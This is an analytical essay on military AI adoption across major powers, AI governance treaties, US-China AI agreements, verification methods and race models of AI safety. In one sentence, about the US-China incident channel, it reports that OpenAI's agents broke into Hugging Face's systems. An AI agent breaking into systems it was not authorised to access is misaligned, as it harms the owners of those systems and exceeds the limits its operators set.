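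China was much of the original reason for the Replicator programme. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who launched it, presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do, but the Pentagon was preparing for a possible war with China.

Civilian leaders then had to push the change through. Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones, not thousands, by its deadline. The problem dated back to at least 2008, when Robert Gates, then defence secretary, compared getting more surveillance drones out of the services to "pulling teeth". Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that in July 2026 Hegseth put unmanned systems under one manager who reports directly to the department's leadership. In September he proposed an entire command for them.

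*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the command is supposed to be set up. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the project with Max Strasiser, an enlisted Navy SEAL. Posen wrote about civilians who need military outsiders as allies, and Strasiser is an unusually good example of such an outsider because he is an enlisted man helping to design a four-star headquarters. They plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October, more than five and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

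One early deadline, 4 December, was for directing the services on career fields in robotics. These career fields may matter more than the headquarters. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that peacetime innovations succeed when senior officers create a way for younger officers to win promotion by practising the innovation. A drone specialist with no prospect of promotion will probably leave or go back to flying aircraft.

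The services have kept some control because each will set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new unified command also requires Congress to pass a law, although the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it did not. Legal reviews of new weapons could also cause delays. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, want these reviews to be faster and treat it as well known that battlefield technology outpaces armed forces.

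Hegseth also issued a new counter-drone directive in October, which a spokesperson justified by citing a "fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). As in Britain in the 1930s, a civilian was pressing the armed forces to take air defence more seriously.

For the United States, then, balance-of-power theory explains why drone doctrine changed, and organisation theory explains why it took so long.

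### Chinese doctrine and the fear of losing command

Chinese strategists expect "intelligentized warfare", in which AI speeds up or takes over much of the work of finding targets, planning and controlling forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon". At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

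The American military strongly influenced Chinese military thinking about AI. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the People's Liberation Army, showed that Chinese strategists closely followed the Pentagon's programmes for AI and autonomy. They hoped to avoid falling behind in a new kind of war, and perhaps to overtake the United States before it had fully adapted. They were also impressed when AlphaGo beat human champions in 2016 and 2017 at Go, a board game that resembles a contest between commanders.

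The PLA also has a domestic reason for wanting AI. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own newspapers complain that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that helps with these tasks could make up for limited experience, but it could also lead officers to rely on advice they cannot check.

Chinese writers disagree about how much to delegate to AI. Kania quotes Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who imagined combat becoming too fast for human minds, forcing people to give machines much of the decision-making. Others doubt that the technology can be trusted that far. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks, unreliable systems and accidental escalation.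 Those articles show what Chinese specialists discuss, which may differ from what commanders will do in a war.

Chinese leaders also have a political reason for caution. The PLA serves the Communist Party, which insists on absolute leadership over the armed forces. An AI that acted on its own would weaken that control, but one that helped senior commanders watch every unit could strengthen it. China may therefore automate much of its information-gathering and planning while leaving important decisions to senior leaders.

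China's diplomatic position is less restrictive than it sounds. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch. That excludes most weapons that people now call autonomous. China has published nothing on how its own forces approve such weapons that is as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have little evidence of whether its conduct matches its stated position.

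Chinese companies also have less power to refuse than Anthropic did. In a 2025 study of PLA contract notices, CSET found that state-owned defence groups and research institutes remained leading suppliers of military AI, alongside many newer private firms. A private company that publicly forbade the PLA to use its model would take an enormous risk. Rivalry with the United States best explains why China wants military AI, and the Party's need for control best explains its unease about autonomous command.

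### Ukraine, Russia, Europe and India

| | Main purpose | Human control | Speed of adoption | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Hold off a larger army | People usually pick targets, while software may complete the attack | Weeks or months | Hundreds of start-ups |
| Russia | Beat jamming and attack in large numbers | Official commitment to human control, with reported exceptions | Slow before 2022, much faster since | Mostly state-linked makers |
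| European NATO members | Deter Russia and fight alongside allies | Shared principles, different national wording | Slow, but faster since 2022 | American and European suppliers |
| India | Deter Pakistan and China | Human responsibility | Slow, with a burst after fighting in 2025 | State firms and start-ups |

Ukraine fits balance-of-power theory best. Its survival is at stake, and it adopted new weapons long before it had settled doctrine for them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation in the last part of a flight could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, because jamming would matter less. At those rates, a unit that needed five to ten drones for one hit would need only one or two. That gives Ukraine a strong reason to automate the last stage, regardless of its written policy.

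Organisation also mattered. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, so drone units did not have to compete for attention inside an older service. Ukraine also lets units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment in an online market. Commanders can reward a useful product within weeks, and manufacturers quickly learn what fails. Horowitz's theory would predict fast adoption here because the drones are cheap and many of the organisations using them are new.

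Russia shows that ambition alone achieves little. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russian forces invaded Ukraine in 2022 without many of the small drones they needed. Heavy losses and Ukrainian success then forced them to adapt. Russia announced a military branch for unmanned systems after Ukraine did, the kind of imitation Waltz expected.

Russia's stated rules and reported practice differ. In 2022 Russia told other governments that people would remain in control of its AI weapons. But Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that the V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine, as Russia's enemy, has a reason to highlight this, but a drone that loses its radio link either acts alone or fails, so Russia has the same incentive as Ukraine to build drones that can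 operate without one.

European governments face the same main military threat, Russia, but write different rules for military AI. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", while France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but leaves room for partly autonomous ones. Australia's partners, including the United States and Britain, also use several formulas for human control, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum. Legal traditions and domestic politics probably explain these differences better than the Russian threat does.

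The Russian threat does explain the change of pace. NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven from Palantir in about six months, which is very fast for an alliance of 32 countries. European companies such as Germany's Helsing and France's Mistral now work with armed forces too, but buying Maven tied NATO's command work more closely to an American supplier.

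India shows that money and organisation matter. It has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and its soldiers fought Chinese troops in 2020, so balance-of-power theory predicts a large military AI effort. India set up a defence AI council and project agency in 2019, but gave the agency only about 1 billion rupees a year, or roughly $12 million. It moved faster after exchanging drone and missile attacks with Pakistan in May 2025, and by July the army chief was announcing drone platoons for infantry battalions. Small drones fit easily into an existing battalion, whereas an AI command system would require the army, navy and air force to share data they have long kept separate.

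### National AI strategies

Imitation has much more influence over civilian policy. Canada announced the first national AI strategy in 2017, and Stanford's AI Index counted 75 by the end of 2023. Rivalry can't explain the order in which countries adopted them, because Finland and the United Arab Emirates published plans in 2017 and Mauritius in 2018, well before many countries with more dangerous neighbours or larger technology industries.

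The strategies also have similar narratives. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compares those of the United States, China, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and enormous change that demanded quick action, though they imagined different roles for the state. Roxana Radu compared twelve strategies in 2021 and found that governments tended to blur the roles of public authorities and private companies, which gives some support to the explanation that companies influence doctrine.

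Governments facing the same new technology might arrive at similar language independently, but ideas also spread through visible channels. In December 2018, the European Commission's coordinated plan asked every EU member to have a strategy by the middle of 2019, regardless of how much AI it had to govern. Rwanda wrote its policy with help from Germany's development agency and The Future Society, a nonprofit that also advises other governments. International advisers can save a small ministry years of work, but they are likely to bring similar priorities to each country.

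These studies compare what governments wrote, and similar wording can hide large differences in spending and enforcement. The Chinese and American strategies are also poor examples of imitation for appearance's sake. China's 2017 plan followed AlphaGo and a series of 2016 White House reports on AI, so its drafters had studied a rival, but they added industrial targets and a date for world leadership that the American reports did not contain. Washington's later AI Action Plan was openly about beating China. Mauritius had no such rival, and for governments in its position a strategy may have been most useful for showing investors that the country was paying attention.

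## Whether rival blocs can share rules for AI

Governments have borrowed one another's language about AI for years without giving anything up. Sharing a rule is harder, because each side has to stop doing something it might have wanted to do and believe that the others have stopped too.

Rival blocs could end up with separate rulebooks, overlapping ones, or a common minimum. Separate rulebooks would force a company that sells software for screening job applicants to build two versions or give up a market, because a product that is legal in one bloc would be illegal or useless in the other. If the rulebooks overlap, each bloc writes its own law, but one careful design can satisfy most of both. Under a common minimum, all governments accept the same short list of limits and otherwise do as they please. Governments need a common minimum for AI in nuclear command, where a mistake in one country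 could destroy another, but hardly need one for hiring software, since Paris and Shanghai can treat job applicants differently without hurting each other.

### How rules cross borders

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of European rules through trade. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law, and it may find it cheaper to follow that law everywhere. Suppose that keeping a separate version for the rest of the world costs $F$ a year, and that extending the European rule to those customers costs $C$. The company will apply the rule worldwide if

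$$F>C.$$

For the EU's AI Act, $F$, the cost of making a separate version for Europe, varies enormously across provisions. If a rule affects how a developer trains a frontier model, a separate version could require a second training run, which almost nobody would pay for. If a rule requires an on-screen notice, the company can show it only to Europeans. Companies should therefore be most likely to follow the Act outside Europe where it covers the training and testing of large models. They can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

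The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the developer must test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that threshold.

In 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies had pressed for more time, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow were late. The delay weakens the Act as a model for other countries, because lawmakers in places like Brazil or Vietnam cannot yet see how these rules work in practice. But the EU did not postpone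 the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act other countries are most likely to copy, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models.

Legislators also copy laws directly, though the EU's categories have spread further than its penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk one. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, has no fines.

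Rival blocs also work together, with less publicity, on technical standards. American, Chinese and European experts sit on the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, which in 2023 published a standard for how organisations should manage AI. The standard is voluntary, but buyers can write it into contracts, and World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Technical standards are probably the easiest rules for rival blocs to share, because engineers can agree on how to document a test without agreeing on what a government may do with AI.

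Aid can spread rules as well as equipment and training, which is part of what China hopes for from WAICO. Officials who learn to regulate AI at seminars run by another country will tend to start from that country's forms and categories. In a treaty, a state makes a promise to other states, so treaties are the most direct route to a common minimum set of rules, and also the hardest.

### The main instruments compared

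| Instrument | Who takes part | Binding force | Main content | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 states, and any company selling AI there | Law, with large fines | Banned uses, high-risk uses, general-purpose models | Neither, but their companies must comply |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Open to states outside Europe; signers include the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan | Binds states that ratify it | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The US signed in 2024; China did not |
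| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts; all UN members | None | Yearly reports on the evidence; discussion | The US voted against the panel's members; China voted for them |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | 88 countries and organisations at its release | None | Wide access to AI, economic growth, trustworthy AI | Both endorsed it |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | None | Outside testing, alerts about serious incidents | Neither signed |

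No instrument in the table both binds governments and includes the two largest AI powers. The declaration that both endorsed is the least demanding. This may be because rivals sign only what does not constrain them, or because governments start with easy promises. The New Delhi summit supports the first explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI" at about the time his government endorsed the summit's declaration.

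The Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty excludes national defence, so it would not limit military AI even if every signatory ratified it. It also allows exceptions for national security and lets each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies.

The UN's new bodies also leave out military uses. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. It is modeled on the UN's climate panel, which made it harder for governments to dispute the basic science but never forced them to cut emissions. Governments can discuss such evidence at the Global Dialogue, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

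On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. UN members took about 17 months just to go from agreeing in principle on a scientific panel to appointing its members. Washington also opposes global governance, so a framework by late 2027 looks very unlikely unless it is voluntary.

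The Paris Call is narrower and more practical. Its signatories on 9 November included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could be useful even in a small group, because a warning about a dangerous failure helps whoever receives it.

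### Where opposing texts agree

Some rules in China and the West already overlap, though nobody negotiated the overlap:

| Subject | Western or American text | Chinese text | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | The EU requires machine-readable marks | Rules in force since September 2025 require hidden and visible labels | China also uses its rules to control information |
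| Testing | The EU requires tests of the most capable models for serious risks | Services that could influence the public need a security assessment | China tests largely for political content |
| Loss of control | The EU's code of practice for developers treats it as a major risk | Xi called in July for measures to "forestall" it | Neither sets a shared point at which developers must stop |
| Help for poorer countries | The General Assembly resolution that Washington proposed in March 2024 | The one that Beijing proposed in July 2024 | Who supplies the technology |

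Labelling is the best example of real overlap, because a company can meet much of what both laws require with one system of hidden marks. The two General Assembly resolutions committed each side to less. China and the United States co-sponsored each other's texts, and both passed without a vote, but neither stopped the chip controls or the accusations of monopoly.

States can also endorse the same rule and then act against it. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time, but China was, and its police continued to use AI to watch Xinjiang. Similar wording is therefore poor evidence of a shared rule without evidence that conduct changed.

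### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest agreement on AI between the United States and China dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. It is a political statement that has no legal force and doesn't provide for inspections. It also covers only the decision itself, so an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still lead a human to launch nuclear weapons.

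Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They signed nothing, Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Officials met in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. This was the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the September meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

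At the White House, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs on it (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators presented American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Each leader therefore had an audience at home that might see a concession as weakness.

The visit still produced an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Both governments announced it on 26 September and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. If AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was not an attack.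 But Beijing might not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They had trade, Iran and AI to discuss, so they had little time to work out rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its report does not specify any guardrails.

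Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, described the agreement more specifically on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of his claim. In the first, people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes". The second, narrower version is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

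Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A broad version would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while a narrow one would let a general personally order an offensive and then release a thousand drones that choose all their own targets. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also vague, since it could mean an officer who studies the evidence or one who clicks "approve" every few seconds.

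Bessent's account is plausible, because Xi had asked for human control two months earlier and the narrow version would restrict either army very little. But the account comes from only one side, and Bessent had reason to make a summit with few results look productive. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts said Trump had little to show for three meetings. China's foreign ministry announced an action plan for "strategic stability" without giving details or dates.

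| Commitment | Date | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments' published accounts |
| A channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Announcements by both governments |
| A further round of the AI dialogue by November | September 2026 | The White House's word |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | November 2026 | Press reports |
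| Humans involved in major military actions | November 2026 | Bessent's word |
| A dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with Russia | November 2026 | A joint declaration, which does not mention AI |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, attributes the November deadline to the White House. The joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to talks on nuclear risks and repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Those talks could cover AI, but the declaration does not require it.

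Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. A joint text that defined "major" and "involved" would let other governments hold both countries to what Bessent described.

### Military rules among many countries

The broadest talks on military AI have lost support over time. The Netherlands and South Korea started these summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its statement. Neither the United States nor China signed, even though none of the summit texts is legally binding.

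Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. They still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used them widely, but few armies thought they needed such lasers. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are already among the most useful weapons in Ukraine.

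In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 over 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from the 42 that Brazil had spoken for a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which quotes the pro-treaty group Lex International naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. The split over negotiations therefore does not follow the AI blocs, since India and Israel signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration while Russia belongs to WAICO.

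The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day over the EU's right to speak, and delegates spent the week in informal session, Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained in Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened:

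| Stage | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

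Løvold works for Lex International, so he was not a neutral observer, but Rauf describes the final changes the same way and also attributes them to Russia. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules.

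A large majority of states at the conference wanted more. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reports that the group puts worldwide support at 130 countries and opposition at only about a dozen. In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States voted for such resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against one in 2025. Its rivals were the same in all three years, so its position depends on who governs as well as on those rivals.

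American officials in Geneva were resisting treaty talks on autonomous weapons the same week that Bessent announced an agreement with China on human involvement. The two positions are compatible if Washington accepts the principle and objects only to being legally bound. But if Washington wanted the broad version of Bessent's promise, it could have proposed it in Geneva, where diplomats were trying to write almost the same commitment.

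Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one among themselves, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 (the Ottawa process) and cluster munitions in 2008 (the Oslo process). Rauf thinks the choice will depend on whether the next two years produce anything. Over 100 countries joined each of the earlier treaties, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Since 2025 Lithuania has left both, and Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, any neighbours that joined would again be bound by rules Russia had not accepted.

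### Does rivalry make agreement pointless?

Those departures are good evidence for the view that rivalry deprives agreements of substance. A state gives up a weapon when it feels safe or does not need the weapon, and takes it back when the danger returns. On this view, the Shenzhen promises are deliberately vague, because precise ones would have constrained at least one of the states making them. The United States tightened its chip controls against China on the day Trump and Xi met. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocks the three leaders for reusing a sentence about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985.

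But the history of that sentence also supports the opposite view. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, two years after agreeing on the sentence. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. They had also set up a hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Enemies can have strong reasons to agree, since each is the main danger to the other.

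The limits that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on depended heavily on their ability to check compliance. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The 1972 missile limits relied on satellites that could count silos. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

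A simple calculation shows why rivalry makes checking more important. Let $G$ be what a state gains by cheating unnoticed, $L$ what it loses if caught, and $p$ the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if $pL>(1-p)G$, which means

$$p>\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch cheats a little more than half the time to deter it. A government that believes "whoever wins AI, wins" may value the gain at nine times the loss, and then inspectors need to catch more than 90 percent of cheats. American and Chinese talk of AI as decisive therefore raises the detection rate that any agreement between them would need.

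A rule requiring human control of drones would fall far short of that standard. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval overnight. Investigators might find evidence in a wreck or a log after an attack, but an inspector counting drones in a warehouse could not tell whether a person or software would choose their targets.

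Large training runs would be easier to check, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer for training records that reproduce the fingerprints. If a fraction $f$ of all chips took part in a forbidden run, a sample of $n$ would include at least one of them with probability of about

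$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1 percent of a country's chips were being used to break the rules, a random sample of 300 would catch at least one about 95 percent of the time, even if the country had millions. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so inspections would reveal little unless Beijing first declared the chips smuggled into China. Washington and Beijing would also have to let foreign inspectors near hardware that holds commercial and military secrets.

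The incident channel needs none of this, because a country gains little by misusing a hotline and may mistake an accident for an attack if it ignores one. Washington and Beijing could test the channel with regular drills, as the Cold War hotline's operators did by sending each other messages every hour.

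## Whether several AI powers are more dangerous than one or two

Washington and Beijing need one hotline to reach each other. Three AI powers would need three, and five would need ten, because $n$ powers form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether those extra pairs make war more likely.

### Two poles or many

Kenneth Waltz thought the world was most stable with two great powers, or poles. Each superpower knows who its main rival is, watches it closely and responds to what it does. Neither needs its allies much, so losing one is not a disaster. With more poles, a government has to guess how strong each of the others is and which of them will fight together, and it may guess wrong. Five powers form ten pairs, and on this view each pair adds a chance of miscalculation. Germany miscalculated in 1914 when it hoped Britain would stay out of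 the war.

Deutsch and Singer made the opposite case in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They saw each pair of states as a chance for cooperation as well as conflict. A state that opposes another on one issue may need its help on the next, which discourages lasting enmity. They also thought governments had limited attention. A state with one rival can give it full attention, while a state with four can give each only a quarter on average, perhaps too little for a quarrel to grow into a war. Their definition of stability also required that no single state become dominant, so a peaceful world empire would not have counted as stable.

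A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. If every pair is as dangerous as the single pair in a two-power world, five powers face about ten times the risk of war. If each power divides its attention equally among its four rivals, and the danger falls in proportion to one side's attention, each pair is a quarter as dangerous and the total risk is still 2.5 times as high. If the danger falls with the attention of both sides, each pair is only a sixteenth as dangerous, and the total risk is about 0.6 times as high. The effect of adding powers therefore depends on how much attention it takes to start a war. AI may weaken Deutsch and Singer's argument because software can watch many rivals at once, although presidents' time will still be limited.

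History doesn't settle it either. The Cold War is the main modern example of a two-pole world, but it began at almost the same time as nuclear weapons appeared, so it is hard to say whether having two poles or having nuclear weapons kept the peace. A Europe of several great powers produced both world wars, but also went from 1815 to 1914 without a general war.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race that none wanted. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbours arm too because they cannot be sure of its intentions, and all of them become less safe. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

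AI does badly on Jervis's second test because the same data centre can be used to serve hospitals or plan air strikes, and a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could each believe they would win a war. The paper finds little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but says China may feel forced to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

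With more than two powers, a security dilemma between two of them can spread to a third. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and named China as a reason. Pakistan, which India's weapons could also reach, tested its own within weeks. An Indian AI programme built to match China's could alarm Pakistan in the same way, regardless of any agreement between India and China.

### How a race erodes safety

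Accidents are a danger as well as war. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the chance of an accident when $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

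A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures hostility. At $e=1$, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. It also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

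$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

with a maximum of 1. A team with many competitors expects to lose, so it seldom expects its own carelessness to matter, and it takes fewer precautions.

For example, let $\mu=1$ and $e=0.5$. Two teams take full precautions, because $1/(0.5\times2)=1$. Five teams choose $1/(0.5\times5)=0.4$, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when hostility stays at 0.5:

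| What the teams know | 2 teams, $\mu=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=5$ | 5 teams, $\mu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Risk is lower when $\mu$ is high, meaning that skill matters more than corner-cutting. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is the middle row at $\mu=5$, where only weak teams cut corners and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. Knowing how rivals are doing also raises the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, which weakens the case that openness will calm a race.

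Hostility between teams matters as much as the number of teams. In the first row, the result depends on hostility $e$ and the number of teams $n$ only through their product, so five teams with a hostility of 0.2 are as safe as two with 0.5. When hostility is 1 and $\mu=1$, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions that the first AI decides everything, that all teams are equally hostile and that nobody can inspect or punish anyone. The model also counts developers rather than states. A world with a single AI pole could still contain a race, because several leading companies are American and compete with one another.

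#### What later models change

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race in which teams repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe teams move faster but risk setbacks and punishment. When victory is close, teams that ignore safety win. In a long race, under some conditions, teams are more cautious than would be best for society. These results held with two teams and with several, so a government deciding whether to regulate would need to know how close the race is to its end as well as how many teams are in it.

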